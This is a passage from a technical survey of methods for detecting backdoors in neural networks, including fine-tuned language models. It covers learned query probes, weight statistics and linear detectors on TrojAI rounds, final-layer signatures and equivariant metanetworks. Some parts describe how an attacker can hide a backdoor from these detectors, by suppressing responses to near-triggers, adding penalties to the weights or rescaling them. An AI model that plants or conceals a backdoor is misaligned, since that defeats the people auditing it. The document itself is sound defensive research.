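| Film reviews | Phrase | 0.89 | 0.50 or less | 0.96 |

MNTD averaged 0.97 and did worst on film reviews. Spectral Signatures did better on those reviews, but it needs the suspect model's training data. Xu and colleagues concede the comparison is not entirely fair, because Spectral Signatures and STRIP were not designed to evaluate whole models.

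The electricity classifier has a single output, which estimates whether a customer is a household or a business. MNTD detected backdoors in these classifiers with AUCs of 0.98 and 1.00 using just ten queries, each of which returns one number. MNTD also worked when its shadow models were less accurate than the models it tested. On CIFAR-10, the clean shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean models being tested.

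Replacing the tuned queries with random ones reduced the AUC by up to 30 points. Another variant, which Xu and colleagues designed to resist evasion, keeps the meta-classifier's parameters at random values and tunes only the queries. Its AUC on the same nine tests averages 0.96, so tuning the queries can account for nearly all of the detector's accuracy.

The version trained only on clean models had an AUC below 0.65 on four of the nine tests, and on two of those it did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues do not establish why. Training without backdoored examples may fail to steer the queries towards inputs on which a backdoor affects the output. The tuned queries on MNIST are consistent with this, since those from the clean-only version looked rather like digits, while those from the full version contained small local patterns.

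### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri and colleagues developed a similar method for image classifiers. Their Universal Litmus Patterns (ULPs) are query images that they tune together with a classifier, also by gradient descent through the training models. The classifier is simpler than MNTD's, with one linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Its inputs are the examined network's logits, the class scores before the network's own softmax. Kolouri and colleagues also penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns, and randomly drop units in the training models to make the patterns less dependent on the details of one architecture.

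The two methods differ more in their training models. MNTD draws its triggers from a broad random distribution and uses only weak shadow models. Kolouri and colleagues designed 20 small triggers by hand and trained about 2,000 networks per dataset, most of them to near state-of-the-art accuracy. Each of their backdoors made the network classify triggered images from one source class as one target class, whereas MNTD's backdoors work on any input. They used ten of the triggers only in the training networks and the other ten only in the test networks.

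The table gives the AUC for one, five and ten tuned patterns. For untuned noise images, it gives the range of AUCs over the same three numbers of queries.

| Dataset and network type | Noise | 1 ULP | 5 ULPs | 10 ULPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG | 0.86–0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.59–0.68 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 0.54–0.61 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 0.55–0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
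| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | 0.50–0.61 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Tuning made a large difference on every dataset except the digits. Using more patterns usually helped, but it slightly worsened results on Tiny-ImageNet. With that dataset's 200 classes, ten patterns give 2,000 numbers per network, as many as there were networks in the collection, so overfitting may be the cause.

The original experiments used different triggers for the training and test models. They therefore do not support the description in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), which retested the method and describes it as assuming that the two share a trigger. All 20 triggers in the original experiments were small patches, though, so the results are weaker evidence about very different triggers.

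### How a query can reveal a backdoor it does not activate

An obvious objection is that ten queries are very unlikely to include a secret trigger by luck, and a backdoor remains dormant without its trigger (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*).

A query may reveal a backdoor without containing the whole trigger, because scores can shift before the predicted class does. Suppose the defender sends the small stop-sign network a stop sign with a faint yellow smudge, (1, 0.1). The backdoored network gives 2 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4, and the version without the backdoor gives 2. Both scores give the label "stop sign", so the defender needs to see the scores to tell the two networks apart with this query.

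Kolouri and colleagues suggest that tuning turns each pattern into a collection of many triggers, so a backdoored network is likely to respond to some part of it. Xu and colleagues speculate that their queries contain small local patterns because most of the planted triggers are small and local. Both explanations are plausible guesses based on how the queries look or how such networks usually work, but neither experiment isolated the cause.

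Backdoors also seem to affect answers to inputs that don't resemble a trigger. On MNIST, answers to a single image of random noise distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an AUC of 0.94. This result was partly due to heavy poisoning, since the default attack used one poisoned image for every two clean ones. When Kolouri and colleagues reduced the ratio to 1%, detection with noise fell to almost 60%, while detection with five tuned patterns stayed above 95%.

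A backdoor may create a general pull towards the attacker's target class. In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested MM-BD, an earlier detector that needs no shadow models and looks for a class whose score can exceed all the others by an unusually wide margin. On CIFAR-10 networks with patch triggers, MM-BD reached an AUC of 0.94 for both SENet18 and ResNet18, but only 0.58 for MobileNetV2 and 0.45 for EfficientNetB0. HTell, a detector from *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), looks for the same pull by feeding random noise to the model's later layers and checking whether the responses concentrate on one class.

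Xu and colleagues also tested MNTD on backdoors that shift every class to the next one, so that no single class is favoured. MNTD still detected them with AUCs above 0.98, which means that a favoured class cannot fully explain its success.

Even plain labels other than the target can help narrow down a backdoor, as Hwang and Seok (2026) proved with an artificial example in *What Response Marginals Miss*. They constructed two families of 24 backdoored models each, in which every model has its own trigger. The defender knows which models are in the family but not which one is the suspect, and tries candidate triggers until one works. Four queries are always enough in one family, but the other can take seven, even though each query returns each label for the same number of models in both families. If the defender learns only whether the target class came up, both families can take 23 queries.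 How much a failed trigger reveals therefore depends on which models return which wrong labels. A real defender would not have a complete list of possible suspects.

An attacker can try to remove these hints. In the stop-sign network, replacing ReLU(3x₂) in the backdoor unit with ReLU(30x₂ − 27) leaves the score for a full sticker at −4. The unit now stays at zero until x₂ exceeds 0.9, so the smudged sign scores 2, as it would in a clean network. The organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge similarly trained their backdoors not to activate on inputs that almost match the trigger.

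Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Finite Probes Suffice* that for any finite set of queries, there are two different ReLU networks that give the same answers to all of them. The proof places a narrow bump in a network's output between the queries, so none of them detects it. A backdoor with a very specific trigger resembles such a bump. They also proved that enough random queries can establish that two ReLU networks are close on average. This does little to rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored network and its clean counterpart can be close on average and still give different answers on inputs with stickers.

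For networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, Sarangi and colleagues showed that 2q + 1 queries almost always determine the function completely, where q is the number of parameters. A smooth network the size of Xu and colleagues' digit classifier would need 562,069 queries, far more than the ten MNTD uses.

These theorems concern telling apart all possible networks. A meta-classifier has an easier task because it only has to separate clean networks from the backdoored ones that attackers produce, and ordinary poisoning evidently leaves traces. Other attacks may not leave traces. Hwang and Seok point to cryptographic constructions that make a backdoor undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power.

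### Learned queries on other tasks

Kahana and colleagues directly compared queries, which they call probes, with weights on four benchmarks unrelated to backdoors. Two benchmarks use small networks that each store one picture by returning the brightness of a point given its coordinates. The task is to identify what the picture shows, which is a handwritten digit in one benchmark and an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST in the other. The other two benchmarks, CIFAR10-GS and CIFAR10 Wild Park, consist of small image classifiers, and the task is to rank them by test accuracy. The score for ranking is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

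The table includes two methods that read weights. One computes summary statistics for each layer. The other, Neural Graphs, treats each network as a graph of connected units and can also take probe answers as input.

| Method | Digits (accuracy) | Clothing (accuracy) | CIFAR10-GS (τ) | Wild Park (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs, weights only | 0.923 | 0.727 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
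| Neural Graphs with 128 probes | 0.976 | 0.745 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| 128 freely tuned probes | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen, 128 probes | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.957 | 0.932 |

Freely tuned probes, which work much like MNTD's queries, matched or beat Neural Graphs without probes on all four benchmarks. With 64 probes instead of 128, they scored 0.873 on the digits benchmark, below Neural Graphs without probes.

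The researchers then replaced the tuned probes with random ones and trained only the classifier. On the clothing networks, 128 random probes gave an accuracy of 0.856, compared with 0.808 for tuned probes. On the other benchmarks, random probes did about as well as tuned ones. The tuned probes had apparently overfitted to the training networks. When gradient descent can set every pixel of every probe independently, it can find low-level patterns that happen to separate those networks but help little with new ones.

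ProbeGen, the method that Kahana and colleagues propose, restricts this freedom. Each probe pᵢ comes from a short code zᵢ through a generator that all the probes share:

pᵢ = G(zᵢ)

Training adjusts both the codes and the generator. For images, the generator is a stack of convolutional layers, which makes neighbouring pixels more likely to form coherent structures. It has no activation functions between its layers, and adding them made overfitting worse. Without them, the generator is linear, so if each code has 32 numbers, every probe is a fixed image plus a weighted sum of at most 32 images shared by all probes.

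However, that restriction cannot explain the gain on the picture-storing networks, because a probe there is a pair of coordinates and a linear generator can produce any pair. As a possible explanation, Kahana and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradient descent tends towards simpler solutions when linear layers are stacked, even when the stack can represent nothing that a single layer cannot. On the clothing networks, 32 ProbeGen probes reached 0.844, a higher score than 128 freely tuned probes achieved.

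These results support using queries to describe networks in general, but they are weaker evidence about backdoors. When a network stores a picture, every answer contains part of it. Accuracy also affects most answers, because less accurate classifiers tend to spread their probabilities more evenly. A predictor given only the spread of each answer's probabilities still reached a τ of 0.877 on Wild Park. Behaviour that appears only with a trigger is harder to sample, which may be why random probes were good enough here, while MNTD and ULPs gained so much from tuning.

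### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Yang and colleagues retested MNTD and ULPs in 2025 and got weaker results than the original papers reported. They trained each detector on networks of three architectures at once, with 256 clean and 256 backdoored networks of each. The table shows the AUC on new networks of the same three architectures, with patch triggers.

| Suspect networks | MNTD | ULPs | ArcGen |
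|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, small convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Traffic signs, SENet18 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, SENet18 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

On CIFAR-10, MNTD had scored 0.92 in its original test, and ULPs had scored up to 1.00. In this experiment, a single detector had to cover three architectures with fewer shadow models than MNTD originally had, and the CIFAR-10 networks were far more accurate than those of Xu and colleagues. The experiment does not show which of these changes mattered most.

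ArcGen, the paper's own method, keeps the tuned queries but adds trainable layers that process the answers before they reach the detector. During training, another network learns to predict each model's architecture from the processed answers, and the added layers learn to prevent this. A penalty also pushes networks with the same backdoor but different architectures toward similar features. Without these two training terms, the traffic-sign results dropped to 0.97, 0.87 and 0.85, close to MNTD's, so the gain comes from how the added layers are trained, not merely from adding them.

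Other successors also use activations from inside the model. HiddenProbe, which Sarangi and colleagues introduced in 2026, records the activations of every hidden layer as well as the final answer. This brings back the ordering problem, so HiddenProbe processes each layer's units as an unordered set. It beat ProbeGen on every benchmark they reported. For example, in ranking classifiers of house-number photographs, it reached a τ of 0.957, compared with 0.873 for ProbeGen.

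The same comparison shows that methods using a model's final outputs do not always outperform methods that read its weights. On the house-number classifiers, a weight-based method scored 0.931, well above ProbeGen. Weight-based methods also scored higher than ProbeGen at ranking small transformers, by 0.911 to 0.898 on digits and 0.914 to 0.885 on news articles. None of these benchmarks involves backdoors.

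Related methods send probes through only one layer. *The Reference Matters* (2026) traces this approach from ProbeGen to ProbeX, which multiplies learned vectors by a single layer's weight matrix and works within a family of models that share an ancestor. MVProbe, the method of *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026), adds other views of the same matrix to recover information that the simple product misses. Probing a single layer takes little enough computation to use on large models, but the defender needs the weights, whereas MNTD and ULPs need only black-box access.

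## Weights turned into features before classification

Researchers who favour weight-based detection argue that a defender can detect backdoors from the parameters alone after turning them into features. One method replaces each layer's weights with a few summary numbers. Another subtracts the weights of the pretrained model that the suspect model was derived from, then keeps only the weights that best separate clean models from backdoored ones. Both did well in most TrojAI rounds where teams tried them.

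### Families of weight statistics

Reese and colleagues describe a detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) that computes statistics from a model's weights and passes them to a standard classifier, such as a random forest. The third column of the table gives the intuition behind each family of statistics. These intuitions are plausible but mostly untested.

| Family | What it measures | Possible trace of a backdoor | Permutation-invariant? |
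|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum, mean, variance, skewness, kurtosis | Range and shape of a layer's values | A few extreme weights that make a unit respond to the trigger | Yes |
| L1, Frobenius and nuclear norms | Overall size of the weights | A strong reaction to a small pattern | Yes |
| Histograms and entropy | The whole distribution of values | A shift too subtle to move the mean or variance | Yes |
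| Singular values, stable rank, condition number | How strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions | An extra direction that carries the trigger | Yes, if each row and column belongs to one unit |

The small stop-sign network shows how the last family works. Its incoming weights form a matrix with rows [2, 0] and [0, 3], whose singular values are 3 and 2. Swapping the units swaps the rows and leaves the singular values unchanged. The stable rank is a rough count of the directions that matter in a matrix A:

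stable rank = ‖A‖²_F / ‖A‖²₂

The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. For singular values of 3 and 2, it is (9 + 4)/9, or about 1.4.

Singular values preserve some information that sorting discards. A layer with rows [2, 3] and [0, 0] contains the same four numbers, so its sorted list is identical. But one of its units uses both inputs and the other uses neither, and its singular values are about 3.6 and 0. Statistics computed one layer at a time still don't capture how a unit's incoming weights relate to its outgoing ones. They also change under rescaling. In the rescaled copy of the stop-sign network, the largest singular value is 30 instead of 3.

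A convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional array, which the defender must flatten into a matrix before computing singular values. Different ways of flattening can give different values, so the defender must flatten every model's weights the same way. The ICSI team also computed statistics for individual channels, which can reveal a local change that a whole-layer summary would dilute. However, a list of channel statistics is not permutation-invariant, because reordering the channels reorders its entries.

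### Norms that overlap and still carry information

Huster and colleagues tested whether backdoored models have larger weights than clean ones, as one might expect because a backdoored model must react strongly to a small trigger. For each ResNet model in TrojAI's September 2022 image-classification round, they computed the Frobenius norm of every tensor (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and averaged the norms. The averages for clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only half the time.

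Huster and colleagues then gave a random forest each tensor's norm instead of the average, and it classified 64% of held-out models correctly. An average hides changes that cancel out, such as a larger norm in one layer and a smaller norm in another, but a random forest can use such combinations. The researchers concede that they have no strong explanation for why the norms are informative.

An accuracy of 64% is too low for a practical detector. On ResNets from the same round, the linear detector using individual weights reached an AUC of 1.0 in cross-validation, so taking norms had discarded most of the available signal.

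### The linear method, step by step

Huster and colleagues train a separate detector for each architecture. The full method, for models that share a pretrained ancestor, has five steps:

1. **Subtract the reference model.** Replace each tensor T with T − T_ref, the change that fine-tuning made to it.
2. **Normalise.** Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its own entries.
3. **Select 25 tensors.** Fit a logistic regression to each tensor separately, measure its AUC on training models held back for validation, and keep the tensors with the best average over several splits.
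4. **Select 1,000 weights.** Within those tensors, compute the AUC that each weight would achieve as a detector on its own. Keep the weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.
5. **Fit the final classifier.** Train a logistic regression on the 1,000 numbers, choosing the strength of its regularisation by cross-validation.

Step 3 prevents large tensors from crowding out small ones. A language model's table of word vectors may have 20 million entries while a normalisation layer has 64, and the 64 may be more informative. Step 4 keeps weights with very low and very high AUCs, because a weight that is consistently lower in backdoored models is as useful as one that is consistently higher.

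### Why subtraction helps

Subtracting the same reference model from every suspect cannot by itself make two groups linearly separable. If R is the reference model, w the vector of coefficients and b a constant, then

w·(T − R) + b = w·T + (b − w·R)

Subtraction shifts each weight by the same amount in every model, so any linear rule for the changes is also a linear rule for the original weights, with a different constant. For the same reason, subtraction does not affect the AUC of a single weight.

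Most of the benefit comes from combining subtraction with normalisation. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the reference model, and the defender has four fine-tuned copies, two of them fine-tuned much more heavily than the others.

| Model | Weight | Change | Standard deviation of the tensor's changes | Normalised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, light fine-tuning | 0.502 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Clean, heavy fine-tuning | 0.508 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 1 |
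| Backdoored, light fine-tuning | 0.506 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 |
| Backdoored, heavy fine-tuning | 0.524 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 3 |

No threshold on the original weights or on their changes separates the clean models from the backdoored ones, because the heavily fine-tuned clean model falls between the backdoored models. After normalisation, any threshold between 1 and 3 separates them, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of how long or how fast each model trained.

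Normalising without subtracting the pretrained values would achieve little here. Those values are far larger than the changes, so they would make the standard deviation almost the same in all four models. Huster and colleagues found normalisation particularly effective when they combined it with subtraction.

Their tests also measured what individual steps contribute. The table gives AUCs on TrojAI's hidden test sets.

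| Round | Full method | Without subtraction | Without tensor selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Subtracting the pretrained model's weights helped in rounds 10, 11 and 15, where the models were built from pretrained ones. It made no difference for the game-playing agents, which had no shared starting model to subtract.

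### Results on the TrojAI rounds

The next table compares the linear method with the ICSI team's statistics and with the best rival that Huster and colleagues found on the public leaderboard. A dash means the source gives no result.

| Round | Linear method | ICSI statistics | Best rival to the linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
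| 12, malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 14, game-playing agents | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 18, malware detection | – | 0.72 | – |

The linear method matched or beat its best rival in three of the five rounds. The rivals were generally designed for a particular round, while Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round. But they submitted seven versions and chose as their main method the one that performed most reliably on these rounds, which biases the comparison slightly in its favor. Both weight-based methods did much worse on round 13, where the test models differed from the training models.

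Detectors with a high AUC did not always give reliable probabilities. A detector that always gives a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of about 0.69 (ln 2). The linear method had the same cross-entropy in round 16, despite its AUC of 0.89. The ICSI detector's cross-entropy was 0.97 in round 18, because it gave a high probability to the wrong answer for some models.

The drop from 0.99 to 0.72 between the last two malware rounds may be partly due to a change in the networks. Judging by the release dates, round 17 used the small feed-forward networks that NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists for Android malware, and round 18 used the ResNet18 and ResNet34 models that NIST lists for malicious network traffic. The task also changed, so these results cannot isolate the effect of network size.

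A team at SRI International, a research institute, summarized each layer more coarsely, using 100-bin histograms of its weights and eigenvalues. Their classifier's AUC was 0.98 on a round of game-playing agents but only 0.68 on the September 2022 image-classification round, where the linear method reached 0.99. It scored 0.67 on a round of PDF malware detectors, apparently the same round on which the ICSI statistics scored 0.99. Reese and colleagues suggest that the histograms may be too coarse and that the classifier may have lost useful information by ignoring the order of the layers.

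### How many labelled models the method needs

Huster and colleagues report that the linear method generally needs about 50 training models. One reason is that, with too few models, the weight-selection step can pick weights that separate clean from backdoored models only by chance. Suppose a defender has ten clean and ten backdoored models, each with ten million weights, and that none of the weights is related to whether a model is backdoored. If the models are ranked by the value of one weight, 2 of the 184,756 possible arrangements of clean and backdoored models separate the two groups perfectly, so about 108 of the ten million weights would do so by chance. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is far below one.

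Fifty models are not always enough to train an accurate detector. TrojAI's ninth round covered three language tasks and three architectures, which left about 23 training models for each combination, and many of the detectors performed poorly. Huster and colleagues added the released test models to the training set, which gave each detector about 93 models. The average AUC on the remaining models was only 0.77, and the lowest was about 0.6.

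### Comparing a suspect with clean fine-tunes

Some weight-based methods need no backdoored training models. In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) modelled what clean weights look like and flagged departures from that pattern. They worked with face-recognition networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model:

1. They took one layer from each of 18 clean networks and treated its weights as a collection of vectors.
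2. They shortened the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
3. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the shortened vectors.
4. They scored each new network by how probable its vectors were under this mixture.

The scores separated 12 other clean networks from 22 backdoored ones with an AUC of 1.0. The mixture does not use the order of the vectors, but the networks' shared ancestor still seems to have helped. The best fit had exactly as many clusters as the layer had vectors, which suggests that each vector changed little from one network to the next.

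The test was also easy. Fine-tuning changed only two layers, and the detector examined one of them. The training procedure gave extra weight to the two people involved in each backdoor, so the detector may also have picked up that difference.

Subtracting the base model's weights may not be enough on its own. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used the weight changes from fine-tuning language models to look for the trigger itself. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the weight change acts on that token's internal representation. These scores were similar even for two unrelated clean fine-tunes (correlation 0.78), because much of the pattern comes from the base model. Khilar therefore converted each score into a number of standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tunes. One of the trigger's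 own tokens then ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models.

Without a comparison to clean fine-tunes, a defender can mistake a normal effect of fine-tuning for a backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports two results that looked like detections when compared with the base model alone but not when compared with clean fine-tunes.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Watch the Weights* that subtracting a model's earlier weights still matters. Their method uses the main singular vectors of the weight change to flag suspicious inputs while the model is running. It caught 93% to 100% of inputs with triggers and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. When they used the weights themselves instead of the changes, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

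### A signature in the final layer

A detector can also test for a specific effect of a backdoor without training on other models. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) looked for such an effect in a classifier's final layer. This layer has one row of weights per class and multiplies each row by the features z that the previous layer produces. For class i, one step of training changes the row Wᵢ as follows:

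Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z

Here η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 if the example's label is class i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the probability the network assigns to class i. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class. In most image classifiers, z comes from ReLU units and is never negative, so each example raises the weights of its labelled class and lowers those of the others.

Suppose an attacker adds a sticker to a stop sign and labels the sign "speed limit". Let z = [1, 0.5, 0] and η = 0.1, and suppose the network gives probabilities of 0.8 to "stop" and 0.1 each to "speed limit" and "warning".

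| Row | yᵢ − ŷᵢ | Change in the row | Sum of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −0.8 | [−0.08, −0.04, 0] | −0.12 |
| Speed limit | +0.9 | [0.09, 0.045, 0] | +0.135 |
| Warning | −0.1 | [−0.01, −0.005, 0] | −0.015 |

In clean training, a row's weights increase only on examples of its own class. If the trigger works on every class, the target row's weights also increase on poisoned images from all the other classes. These images keep many of the features of their true classes, so the target row gains positive weight on a wide range of features.

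Fields and colleagues average the weights in each row and check whether the highest average is an outlier, using Dixon's Q test:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Using row sums instead of averages gives the same Q. If a classifier with eight classes has row averages of −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08, then Q = 0.06/0.11, or about 0.55. This exceeds 0.468, the threshold for 90% confidence with eight classes, so the test flags the model and identifies the last class as the likely target. The test is permutation-invariant because reordering the hidden units does not change a row's average.

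Fields and colleagues tested 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI models. For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. For photo-filter triggers, the paper gives a false-alarm rate of 9% but two different miss rates, 2% in the text and 16.3% in the table. Fields and colleagues chose these thresholds on the models they were testing, so the error rates on new models would probably be somewhat higher.

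The test also perfectly separated 40 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from 20 clean ones. It failed on an age classifier, where the backdoor raised the target row's average, but the average started so low that the row still did not stand out. The test should also work poorly on a backdoor that shifts every class to the next one, because no single row gains more than the rest.

An attacker can hide the signature by adding a training penalty that keeps the target row's average close to the others. When Fields and colleagues did this, accuracy on clean traffic signs fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the training left an unusual cluster of slightly negative weights. Rescaling the weights may also hide the signature, and it doesn't change the network's answers. For example, if the target row is [4, −1] and another row is [0, 1], their averages are 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the first hidden unit's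 incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the target row to [0.4, −1], with an average of −0.3, and leaves the other row unchanged. Rescaling fails if the target row has the larger weight for every hidden unit.

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same signature in language models fine-tuned to find software defects or duplicate code. They found no clear shift in the target class's weights, even when they froze the pretrained weights and trained only the classification layer. They suggest that larger models spread the effect over more weights and that the triggers used, such as a line of code that does nothing, require smaller changes. The original argument also assumes that features are never negative, which is not true of many language models. Dixon's test could not have helped because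 both tasks had only two classes, and Q always equals 1 with two rows.

### How far the successful inputs are from raw weights

These results weaken the strongest argument against using raw weights. Subtraction only shifts the weights, and selection only discards some of them. A linear classifier that uses 1,000 selected weights is still a linear classifier of the full list, with a coefficient of zero for every other weight. Normalisation is the only step in the linear method that does more than shift or discard weights. The stored weights of fine-tuned models therefore seem to contain a signal that a very simple rule can detect, even without a reference model, since the version without subtraction still reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.97 on those rounds.

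The results also support a more modest objection, that a long list of weights is a poor input when labelled models are scarce. Selecting weights is a form of feature extraction, because it uses the labels to reduce millions of numbers to 1,000. Huster and colleagues selected weights in every version they tested, so their experiments do not show how well a classifier would do with the complete list. For most networks trained from random starts, the defender also needs features that do not change when neurons are reordered, such as sorted values or singular values.

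None of these TrojAI results directly compares features computed from weights with features computed from answers to queries. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports a small comparison using full fine-tunes of a language model with 270 million parameters. A script summarised each model's weight changes on one page, and a larger language model read the page and judged whether the fine-tune was suspicious. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When it instead read a page comparing the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models on six example tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

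## Classifiers designed to read raw weights

Some researchers attribute the poor results with raw weights to the classifiers used. Standard classifiers treat each position in the list of weights as meaningful, but the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. A classifier designed to ignore this order could read the weights without sorting or summary statistics and learn its own features from the labelled models. Such classifiers have detected backdoors well in some tests, but simple layer statistics have often matched or beaten them.

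### Four coefficients instead of thirteen

Reese and colleagues explain the approach of the SRI International team with a function of three numbers, x₀, x₁ and x₂, which could be three weights in arbitrary order. A second-order function has a constant, a term for each input and a term for each product of two inputs:

f(x) = a + Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

This gives 13 coefficients: one a, three bᵢ and nine cᵢⱼ. Now suppose that reordering the inputs must never change the result. The three bᵢ must then be equal, just as a linear classifier that ignores order must give every unit the same coefficients. Reordering can also turn any square into any other square, and any mixed product into any other mixed product, but never a square into a mixed product. The nine cᵢⱼ therefore reduce to two, c₀ for squares and c₁ for mixed products. Four coefficients remain:

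f(x) = a + b·Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁)·Σxᵢ² + c₁·(Σxᵢ)²

The number of coefficients stays at four regardless of the number of inputs. Without the constraint, a function of N inputs has N² + N + 1 coefficients, or about a million for 1,000 inputs. With fewer coefficients to fit, a classifier needs fewer labelled networks. The constraint also prevents it from learning a false rule about particular positions.

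The function is also quick to compute, because it needs only the sum of the inputs and the sum of their squares. The sum of squares adds information that a linear classifier lacks. For example, the lists [1, 3] and [2, 2] have the same sum, but their squares add up to 10 and 8.

### From sums to contractions

A layer's weights form a matrix, and both its rows and its columns can be in any order. For matrices, the SRI team replaced simple sums with tensor contractions, which multiply entries together and add up the products over some of the positions. One example is

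Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ Xᵢₖ Xₗₖ Xₗⱼ

The result Y has the same shape as the weight matrix X, and swapping two rows of X swaps the same two rows of Y. A function is called equivariant if reordering its input reorders its output in the same way. Reordering the rows of X therefore doesn't change the sum of all the entries of Y.

The incoming weights X of the small stop-sign network have rows [2, 0] and [0, 3], so Y has rows [8, 0] and [0, 27]. Multiplying each entry of Y by the matching entry of X and summing gives 2 × 8 + 3 × 27 = 97. A layer with rows [2, 3] and [0, 0] contains the same four numbers but gives 169. Each total is the sum of the fourth powers of the layer's singular values, so contractions can provide information that the ICSI team computed as a separate feature.

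A contraction can also span two layers. For each hidden unit in the stop-sign network, multiply the incoming weight from the sticker input by the unit's outgoing weight, then add up the products:

| Network | Raw weights | Sum over units |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | [2, 0, 0, 3, 1, −2] | −6 |
| Backdoored, units swapped | [0, 3, 2, 0, −2, 1] | −6 |
| Backdoored, unit B rescaled | [2, 0, 0, 30, 1, −0.2] | −6 |
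| Backdoor removed | [2, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0] | 0 |
| Clean, same sums of weights | [3, 3, −1, 0, 1, −2] | 3 |

This sum is the same for all three backdoored networks and different for the clean ones. Rescaling does not change it, because the factor of ten cancels. In this example, the sum equals the change in output that a sticker causes. A real network is harder to read, because ReLU units may be switched off along some paths and the defender does not know which inputs carry the trigger. The classifier has to learn from labelled models which contractions matter.

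### Stacking the layers

Contractions with many factors are expensive, so the SRI team built complicated ones by stacking simple ones. Each layer of their classifier has three steps:

1. A linear step turns the number at each position of the weight matrix into several features.
2. A pooling step combines features across positions. For a weight matrix, it keeps some features as they are, averages others over a row or a column, multiplies some pairs at the same position, and applies the contraction shown above.
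3. Another linear step mixes the results at each position.

The classifier applies a smooth activation function between its layers. After the last layer, it averages over all rows and columns, which turns equivariant features into permutation-invariant ones. The SRI team also made the classifier ignore the order of the examined network's layers, hoping it would then work on unfamiliar architectures.

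### Neural functionals and graph metanetworks

Other researchers have built networks that take whole networks as input, called neural functionals or metanetworks. Early neural functionals read fully connected and convolutional networks using equivariant layers, and later ones added attention. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) also describes universal neural functionals, which automatically work out the equivariant layers for a new architecture. According to Reese and colleagues, SRI's classifier looks for complicated properties of a single weight matrix, such as those that depend on its eigenvalues, while neural functionals look for simpler properties of the whole network. A neural functional can therefore relate a unit's incoming weights to its outgoing ones, as the sticker sum does.

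A graph metanetwork represents each unit as a node and each weight as a label on the edge between two nodes. In each round of message passing, every node combines the messages from its neighbours, and each message depends on the sender and the weight of the edge. The order in which a node combines messages doesn't matter, so renumbering the units does not change the result. In the stop-sign network, one round can carry the weight of 3 from the sticker input to unit B. A second round can carry it along B's outgoing edge, which has weight −2, so two rounds are enough to compute the −6 in the table.

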